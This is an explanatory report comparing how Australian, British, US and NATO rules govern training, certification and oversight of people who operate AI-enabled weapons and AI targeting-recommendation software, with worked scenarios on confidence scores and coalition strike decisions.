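Australia's approach can include human approval of each attack. The ADF's 2021 concept describes an armed platform that waits for a person to confirm each engagement and does not fire if it loses communications. A force could build the radar-hunting drone in the same way if it accepted that jamming could prevent the drone from firing.

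Spreading human control across a weapon's life cycle has support beyond Australia. *CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.2* (2022) reproduces guiding principles that states affirmed at the talks, under which human-machine interaction may take place at various stages of the life cycle. Under the draft text in the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control across the lifecycle" and make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. Training would therefore remain important under an agreement based on that text.

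Australian campaigners want a treaty with firmer limits. SafeGround's *Australia’s Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy* calls for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on any that cannot be used with meaningful human control. SafeGround's *Australia and LAWS* (2025) criticises Australia for insisting on a forum where a few states can block agreement.

According to Devitt and Copeland, an Australian Senate committee recommended in 2015 that the government support international efforts to regulate autonomous weapons, because it was not convinced that existing law was enough. A later subcommittee decided that existing law was adequate, but said personnel needed appropriate training in the limits of these systems.

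### The March 2026 Defence AI policy

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) turn part of this approach into policy. They apply to the department, the ADF and the Australian Submarine Agency, and set three requirements:

- Lawfulness: personnel must follow Australian and international law from research to disposal, and seek early legal advice on any weapon that uses AI.
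- Values-based principles: an identifiable official must be accountable for outcomes. AI must also be explainable, reliable and secure, and its designers must consider its effects on people and reduce unintended bias and harm.
- Proportionate controls: the strength of the controls must match the likely and potential consequences of using the AI.

The policy lists training among the layers of control, together with testing, procedures and reviews after use. Its most specific training rule applies to the "Accountable Officer", the official responsible for a system at its current life-cycle stage. This officer must choose a suitable way for people and the AI to work together, and ensure that users are trained and supported to a degree "commensurate with the risk".

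The policy sets no syllabus, pass mark or renewal date, and does not require anyone to certify operators. An officer could set a one-day course for one system and a six-month course for another. This flexibility makes sense for a policy that covers both office software and weapons, but it leaves the officer to decide how much training is enough.

The answer depends partly on how the officer measures risk. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong object once in 1,000 launches, and headquarters software recommends a wrong target once in 1,000 recommendations. If the force launches the drone twice a month, it can expect one such attack about every 42 years. If the software makes 200 recommendations a day, it will produce about 73 wrong ones a year. Officers may reject most of these, but their ability to do so depends on training. A force that considered only the error rate per use would give the two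 systems the same priority.

Like JSP 936, and unlike Directive 3000.09, the Australian policy clearly covers decision-support software. It may also share JSP 936's gap for simple missile seekers that follow fixed rules, because it defines AI as a system that "infers" how to produce its outputs.

The policy also partly answers the concern about divided responsibility. The Accountable Officer changes as a system moves from purchase to service, and the department must document each transfer. Before handing over, the outgoing officer must tell the incoming one about the system's risks, limitations and controls. If the drone later attacks an airport radar, investigators can check whether the officer responsible for training knew that it might. But even with every transfer documented, each officer could pass on the same mistaken assumption.

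### Criticism that the policy is thin

The policy contains principles but few instructions for applying them. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, calls it "the right policy" but reports criticism from the news site The Conversation that it lacks detail on implementation. The article finds no published operational standard for a commander who has to act on an AI system's target recommendation. It illustrates this gap with a decision that must be made in 90 seconds.

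Instructors can teach the law of war and explain how the software works, but they have no standard against which to assess a commander. The article proposes a course module on AI-derived targeting for new officers and staff college students. It suggests starting with current policy and the established law on command responsibility, because courses take even longer to change than doctrine.

The Cove is a forum for debate, so the article is not an official finding. The article says that Defence is still reviewing its doctrine, and the force may have classified or unpublished instructions. The evidence therefore shows a gap in the published rules, but it does not show that Australian commanders have no guidance.

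The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* raises a narrower problem. It considers the risk-based approach sound but questions how the rules on traceability and accountability will work for systems that learn in the field. If the radar-hunting drone learned new signals during a deployment, its crew would have been trained on its earlier behaviour. The force could prevent this by allowing the drone to learn only between missions, but the drone would then adapt more slowly to the enemy.

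APLN's *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces* recommends that higher-risk AI meet readiness thresholds before the force deploys it. The proposed thresholds cover data standards and how well systems work together. Defence could add a training threshold, such as a minimum score in exercises that include false alarms.

### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires Australia to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The Department of Defence told the parliamentary inquiry that it reviews new and materially modified weapons before buying them and before using them in operations. It said it would not deploy a weapon it could not use lawfully.

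The review can lead directly to training requirements. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes how reviewers consider whether a weapon needs its own practical training or rules of engagement. Devitt and Copeland go further, arguing that a thorough review must ensure operators understand the weapon's functions, limitations and the likely consequences of using it. Lawyers might approve the drone for use only by crews who can identify every civilian radar in the search area.

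However, a legal review mainly examines the weapon and its intended use. Lawyers may approve the drone years before most of its crews join the force, on the assumption that those crews will receive good training. Someone else then has to check that the training took place.

The Human Rights Commission criticised the review process for lacking transparency and accountability. States do not have to disclose the results, and no mechanism makes them carry out a review. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the rule, had earlier reported that civil society organisations and a few states doubted whether better national reviews were the best response to autonomous weapons.

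The 2025 UN draft would require another review of a weapon when a change, such as a software update, significantly affects how it identifies, selects or engages targets, or its expected effects. The Cove article proposes that Defence set a similar trigger for decision-support software whose underlying model changes. Neither proposal would determine whether the crew also needs retraining.

### Audit and parliamentary scrutiny

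Inside Defence, the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre is responsible for developing ways to monitor compliance with the AI policy. It also promotes the use of AI and works on professional standards for the AI workforce. Combining these roles may help the centre spot training problems early, but it could also make the centre reluctant to slow projects it supports.

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which is outside the department, reports to Parliament on Defence's performance. It could audit training for AI-enabled weapons, although the policy does not require it to. Parliamentary committees can also question officials about this training. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security oversees the defence intelligence agencies, whose software may contribute to choosing targets.

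An auditor would find "commensurate with the risk" a difficult standard to apply. As with US training, the auditor could start by comparing the syllabus with the weapon's known limits. In Australia, those limits should appear in the documents in which an Accountable Officer accepts the weapon's risks. The auditor could then check whether the crews' pre-deployment exercises tested those limits.

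## Applying NATO guidance and working with allies trained to other rules

NATO members agree on principles and standards, and each government decides how to put them into its own orders, courses and examinations. NATO does not certify the people who operate its members' weapons. The United States and the United Kingdom are members, while Australia is a partner that can adopt NATO standards.

Differences between countries' rules matter most when their forces fight together, because a crew trained under one country's rules may use a weapon, or act on a recommendation from a computer system, that another country built and tested under different rules.

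### The Principles of Responsible Use

NATO's first AI strategy, which defence ministers endorsed in October 2021, set out six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI. NATO's *Innovation and technology* lists them as lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The revised strategy of July 2024 made implementing them a priority, according to NATO (2024). Breaking Defense (2024) reported that NATO had released only a summary of the new strategy, with few details.

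None of the six principles deals specifically with training, but several depend on it. For example, a crew might operate a loitering munition whose software recognises vehicles. Lawfulness, as quoted in Security Affairs' *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, includes compliance with the law of war, so the crew needs to know that law. Explainability has little value unless someone has taught the crew what the display means. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, so the crew needs to be able to recognise such behaviour.

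NATO's principle on responsibility calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", the same words used in the first of the US Department of Defense's AI principles, adopted in 2020. It therefore doesn't help a course writer who finds "appropriate" too vague in the US directive.

### The Data and AI Review Board

In October 2022 the ministers endorsed a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn the principles into practical tools. Each member nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. According to NATO (2022), one of the board's main products will be a certification standard for responsible AI. It will be a process standard, which normally sets out the steps an organisation should follow and does not measure how well the finished system or its operators perform.

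The board has more influence over NATO's own bodies than over member states. People who run AI projects inside NATO are to assess them periodically against the six principles, and NATO bodies will have to comply with the certification standard once the board issues it. Member states can choose whether to use the board's tools, and the board could not require the US Army, for example, to show how it trains the crew of a loitering munition.

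Self-assessment is also a weak check on training, because a project leader who did not think to teach operators about false alarms is unlikely to notice the omission when reviewing the project.

The board started work on the certification standard in February 2023, and the British MOD described it as still in development in November 2024. NATO's page, updated on 30 November 2026, records the start of the work but not its completion, so the standard is probably unfinished or unpublished.

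### The standard for drone operators

NATO also has a standard for training people who fly drones. Countries adopt it through a standardization agreement, STANAG 4670, and a separate publication, ATP-3.3.8.1, now contains the requirements. NATO's directive on producing standards describes agreement to implement them as voluntary (NATO, 2018). Ratification and implementation are separate steps, so a country can ratify a standard years before it changes any of its courses.

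In the first edition, NATO's *Recommended Guidance for the Training of Designated Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operator (DUO)* (2009), participating countries agreed to recognise each other's operators as qualified on a specific type of drone if those operators had trained under the guidelines. Each country's services certify their own operators through examinations and flight checks, and national rules determine how recently an operator must have flown. A country has implemented the agreement once it issues the necessary orders. A country that wants to depart from the agreement must register a reservation.

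The 2009 edition mainly lists a pilot's skills, such as reading the weather, planning a route, talking to air traffic control and handling emergencies. The only "autonomous system" it mentions is one that changes heading according to its flight plan while the operator monitors it, and it does not cover software that chooses targets. It also advises against testing manual flying skills on drones that have no manual controls, so automation can shorten the training. Automatic target recognition lengthens the training, because operators must also learn what the software mistakes for a target.

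Later editions kept the emphasis on flying. The 2016 publication was still called guidance, but NATO's *Minimum Training Requirements for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operators and Pilots* (2019) set minimum requirements, and a standards catalogue lists it as current. Another catalogue, GlobalSpec, says the 2019 publication aims to establish the skills needed to fly in particular classes of airspace. A catalogue entry for NATO's *ATP-3.3.8.1* (2019) lists separate annexes for basic qualifications and for combined or joint missions, but marks that version as superseded. Readers who need the current text can check NATO's own database.

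A newer edition may already be in force. Haider (2024), in *Introducing NATO’s New UAS Training Methodology*, describes a draft that sorts drone operations by risk into three categories:

- **Open:** small drones that stay in sight of the operator, usually below 400 feet.
- **Specific:** more demanding flights, such as those beyond the operator's sight.
- **Certified:** large drones that fly far or high, whose operators need training comparable to that of an aircraft pilot.

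The draft assigns points for the drone's weight, the airspace, whether it flies out of sight, its weapons or other payload, and any passengers. Haider expected final approval in 2025, but there is no public confirmation that NATO has issued the new edition.

None of these factors measures how autonomous the drone is. Two loitering munitions of the same weight would fall into the same category even if one needed an operator to pick every target and the other found its own. The draft's rule on weapons also fits loitering munitions badly. It puts armed drones in at least the Specific category if they carry a *releasable* payload heavier than 1 kilogram, but a loitering munition strikes the target with the whole aircraft and releases nothing. Flying beyond the operator's sight would probably put it in that category anyway.

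At their July 2026 summit, the NATO allies committed to training five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027. The text of the commitment (NATO, 2026) does not set a standard for that training. If an army with 1,000 operators kept them all and reached 5,000 by the deadline, four in five would have less than 18 months' experience. Some of these new operators would probably have to teach the next group.

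### The AI Handbook

The most useful NATO-related document for commanders is Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026), in *The JAPCC AI Handbook*. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) is a NATO-accredited centre in Kalkar, Germany. The handbook explains machine learning without mathematics, so that commanders can ask suppliers and staff the right questions. It warns against trusting machine outputs too much, and warns that systems can fail unpredictably in conditions their training data did not cover.

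The handbook treats AI as a decision-support tool and stresses keeping a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". The US directive is broader, because it lets senior officials approve a weapon that selects targets unsupervised. A commander who has read the handbook will know to ask which vehicles a munition tends to confuse, but will still need someone to answer.

### Which NATO documents are binding

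| Document | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Principles of Responsible Use | NATO and its members, as a political commitment | NATO project leaders assess their own work; NATO has no inspectors for members' weapons |
| Review board's certification standard | NATO bodies, once issued; optional for members | NATO bodies |
| STANAG 4670 | Countries that ratify and implement it, subject to reservations | National services examine operators; countries report to NATO on implementation |
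| July 2026 commitment on operator numbers | Members, as a political commitment | No published arrangement |
| AI Handbook | Nobody | Nobody |

When a soldier is under a binding order to meet a NATO standard, the order comes from the soldier's own country. An inspector should therefore ask for the national instruction that implements STANAG 4670. That instruction should cite the agreement's number.

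### One weapon under four sets of rules

Suppose a crew marks a search area on a map and launches a loitering munition. The munition attacks the first vehicle that its software, trained on images, identifies as a particular model of rocket launcher. An operator can call off the attack as long as the video link works.

The US directive classes this as an autonomous weapon system because the operator has chosen a model of vehicle rather than particular vehicles. The system needs senior review because the exemptions for operator-supervised weapons cover only defensive uses.

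| Question | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be trained? | Operators and commanders | Users, including those who decide whether to employ the munition | Users | The person controlling the drone |
| In what? | Capabilities, limits, doctrine, TTPs, law and rules of engagement | Behaviour, performance, limits and how far to trust the system | Whatever the Accountable Officer considers in proportion to the risk | Mainly flying, airspace and emergencies |
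| Who certifies? | The military service | JSP 936 names nobody; instructors assess trainees under JSP 822 | The AI policy names nobody; the 2019 paper describes certification before acceptance and again before deployment | The national service |
| What triggers retraining? | No set trigger for operators; the service reviews the course periodically | No set trigger for operators; an equipment upgrade prompts a new training analysis | Preparation for a deployment, according to the 2019 paper | National rules on recent practice |
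| Who outside the unit checks? | Three senior officials before fielding; auditors may | Defence auditors from outside the organisation | The national audit office may | Nobody from NATO |

The biggest difference is that only the US directive requires a service to certify, not just train, operators of this munition in both its use and the law. An ally may still learn very little from an American certificate, because the directive does not require it to include a test score. A British operator might have no equivalent certificate but have a detailed record of the training objectives they met. A commander who receives operators from both countries should ask for their results in exercises that included false targets.

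One ally's approval of the munition does not show that it would satisfy another's rules, because the US directive's requirements depend mainly on whether a person or the weapon selects the target, while the British and Australian policies apply to weapons that use AI. If the makers changed the munition so that an operator had to pick each vehicle on a screen, it would no longer need US senior review, but both AI policies would still apply. If they instead kept it autonomous and replaced the learned software with a fixed list of shapes, the US duties would remain, but the two AI policies might no longer apply.

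If a software update added a second model of rocket launcher, it could lead to another senior review in the United States, new tests in Britain and another legal review in Australia. It would not affect NATO's flying standard, because the munition would fly as before. None of the four sets of rules automatically suspends an operator who learned only the old version.

A NATO qualification could mislead a coalition commander. It might show that an operator can plan a route and deal with a lost link, but the operator may never have practised responding when the software mistakes a civilian lorry for a rocket launcher.

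### Using an ally's weapon

If Britain bought this munition from the United States, the American duty to certify operators would not apply to the British operators. The directive binds only the US defence department, and its paragraph on foreign sales (1.2.e) refers to the usual procedures for protecting technology but does not mention the buyer's training. If an Australian joined a US crew, however, the US service should probably certify that person, because the weapon would still belong to the United States and the duty covers "operators" without limiting the word to Americans.

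Under paragraph 113 of Britain's JSP 936, the responsible AI officer (RAISO), or a delegate, must be satisfied that foreign AI meets UK policy, and the MOD requires a statement of ethical assurance. The rule is weaker when Britain shares its own AI with an ally. The officer "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the ally will use it in line with UK policy.

Meeting the import rule depends on what the seller discloses. British instructors need to know which vehicles the munition misidentifies, but the Americans may keep those test results secret, even from allies. Paragraph 64 recommends finding another way to reach sufficient understanding when full access is impossible. Britain could, for example, test the munition against vehicles common where it will operate. These trials would take time and use up several munitions, but would give instructors their own evidence to teach from.

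In November 2024 the MOD described how to make allies' AI compatible, both ethically and technically, as "a live discussion".

### Ninety seconds to decide

The Cove's article on AI-derived targeting presents a harder case, one that involves no autonomous weapon. An Australian commander receives a target recommendation from an AI model supplied by a coalition partner. The partner's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, spent 16 hours piecing together the target's movements. The commander sees a confidence score of 0.94 and has 90 seconds to authorise a strike. The Australian legal officer has 30 of those seconds to give advice.

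The commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own, makes up a question to check the intelligence, and authorises the strike. The strike goes well only because the improvised procedure happens to be sound.

An Australian commander must follow Australian law, whoever built the software. An article in The Cove calls the American, British and NATO wordings on human judgment "siblings" that rest on the same law of war, including Additional Protocol I. This is broadly right, although the United States has not ratified that protocol and shares mainly customary law with Britain and Australia. The article warns, however, that in practice commanders work to whichever standard the partner has built into the tool.

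Directive 3000.09 would not help here even if the partner were American, because it does not cover decision-support software. If a US crew carried out the strike with a homing missile, the Australian commander could not use that crew's certificate to judge the quality of the recommendation.

The British and Australian AI policies do cover such software, and NATO's principles apply to AI in general. Paragraph 42 of JSP 936 recommends that, when AI advises an operator, the project team identify other sources of information and where they came from, to show how much the AI influences the decision. In the scenario, that could mean telling the commander in advance which drone feed or human report could confirm the target without using the partner's model.

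### What a score of 0.94 means

Commanders need to understand confidence scores before they face a deadline. Suppose the partner's testers found that 94% of recommendations with this score were correct, in trials where half of the candidates were real targets. That is equivalent to odds of 0.94 ÷ 0.06, or about 15.7 to 1. In the actual operation, perhaps only one candidate in ten is a real target. If the software is otherwise just as good at telling them apart, the odds become:

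15.7 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 1.74 to 1

The recommendation then has about a 64% chance of being correct, although the screen still shows 0.94. Real software may be better or worse, and some scores are not meant as probabilities. The commander could not work this out in 90 seconds, but the partner could supply the trial conditions before deployment and instructors could explain them.

Even a reliable score leaves considerable risk over several strikes. The target in the scenario is one of seven on a list. If each had a true 94% chance of being correct and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.94⁷, or about 35%.

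### The Cove's proposed procedures

The Cove suggests five procedures that units could try out before their next exercise, without waiting for new doctrine.

| Procedure | What the unit would do |
|---|---|
| Call and response | The operator reads out the recommendation, confidence score, model and source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each one |
| Bias flag | Staff mark recommendations that come from a partner, a recently updated model or data of unknown origin |
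| Second pair of eyes | Another authority must agree to strikes above a set level of risk |
| Legal script | The legal officer asks five set questions, including whether evidence independent of the AI supports the target |
| After-action trigger | The unit records the model, score, checks and flags for each strike, for later review |

These would be better than improvising, but they may not all fit into 90 seconds. If the call and response takes 20 seconds, the five legal questions take 10 each and the second authority needs 30, the total is 100 seconds. The legal questions alone would take 50 seconds, but the legal officer in the scenario has only 30. The article allows for a shorter version of the call and response and a limit on how long the second authority may take.

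Units could save more time if the legal officer established before the shift what the Australian rules of engagement allow, which model the partner is using and when the partner last updated it. Units still have to judge during the shift whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, because people may have moved.

In a coalition where every recommendation comes from a partner, every recommendation would carry the bias flag, and staff would soon ignore it. The flag also does not stop a strike, since it changes only the paperwork and the later review. It would be more informative if the unit reserved it for unusual cases, such as a model that the partner updated that week or has never tested in that kind of terrain.

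A second authority who looks at the same screen may accept the same mistake. The legal script deals with this better because its first question is about verification independent of the AI.

The after-action records could eventually show whether the scores are reliable. If recommendations scored at 0.94 proved wrong in 20 of 100 strikes, when about six would be expected, the unit should stop relying on the score. But the records would cover only strikes that went ahead, so they would not show how often commanders rejected good recommendations. It can also be hard to establish afterwards whom a strike hit.

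Following a procedure also does not prove that anyone thought about the decision. A commander could acknowledge all four items in the call and response automatically. The Cove article discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly recommended people as targets in Gaza. Officers are said to have approved its recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military rejected the press reports behind such claims, calling their figures "baseless in fact", and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Without trying to settle the dispute, the article argues that a force needs to protect commanders' judgment from the influence of the recommendation, as well as give them steps to follow.

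Beyond the five procedures, the article recommends that the defence department publish a standard for each combination of targeting phase, speed of decision and role of the AI. Five phases, three speeds and three roles give 45 combinations, and the article does not specify what the standards should contain. The department could start with time-sensitive strikes based on an AI recommendation, where commanders have the least opportunity to ask for advice.

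### A shared allied qualification

Allies could instead train people to one standard before they deploy, and some of the structure for this already exists. STANAG 4670 provides for mutual recognition, and NATO (2026) announced in July that it would extend its multinational flight training scheme to drone operators. The scheme has 20 members and 16 training centres in eight countries.

The European Union has tried something similar on a small scale. According to Defence Industry Europe's *European Defence Agency delivers first EU-wide FPV drone pilot training in Latvia*, pilots from 14 member states trained together for six days. An agency official said it was essential for them to learn common tactics, techniques and procedures.

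A shared qualification would let operators move between allied units without repeating a course, and their commanders would know roughly what the operators had learned. The allies would need a common final test, or at least an agreement to share scores. If they only recognised each other's certificates, one country might pass operators who catch nine out of ten false recommendations while another passed those who catch six, and a coalition commander could not tell the two groups apart.

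NATO standards also change slowly. The NATO (2018) directive extended the usual review cycle from three years to five, although it added a fast-track procedure for urgent needs. A standard that listed the weaknesses of particular software would soon be out of date. It would be more practical to test general skills, such as recognising automation bias and asking what conditions a score depends on. The country that owns each tool would then tell its allies whenever the tool's limits changed.

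The common part of the training would have to leave out national law. A shared course could teach Australian and American officers to question a recommendation in the same words, but their rules of engagement may differ, so each country would need to test its own people on them. Existing schemes are for people who fly drones, but the Cove scenario involves a commander reading a screen. The allies would have to create a separate qualification for that role, and Australia would need an invitation to take part.

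The Cove's procedures are cheaper and could start much sooner, so an Australian unit has little reason to wait for an allied agreement. It could run the 90-second scenario with a partner's staff and include some wrong recommendations. Observers would count how many wrong recommendations commanders rejected, and how many correct ones they approved in time, with and without the procedures. Since the article says to commanders, "You can say no," refusal should be the right answer in some runs.
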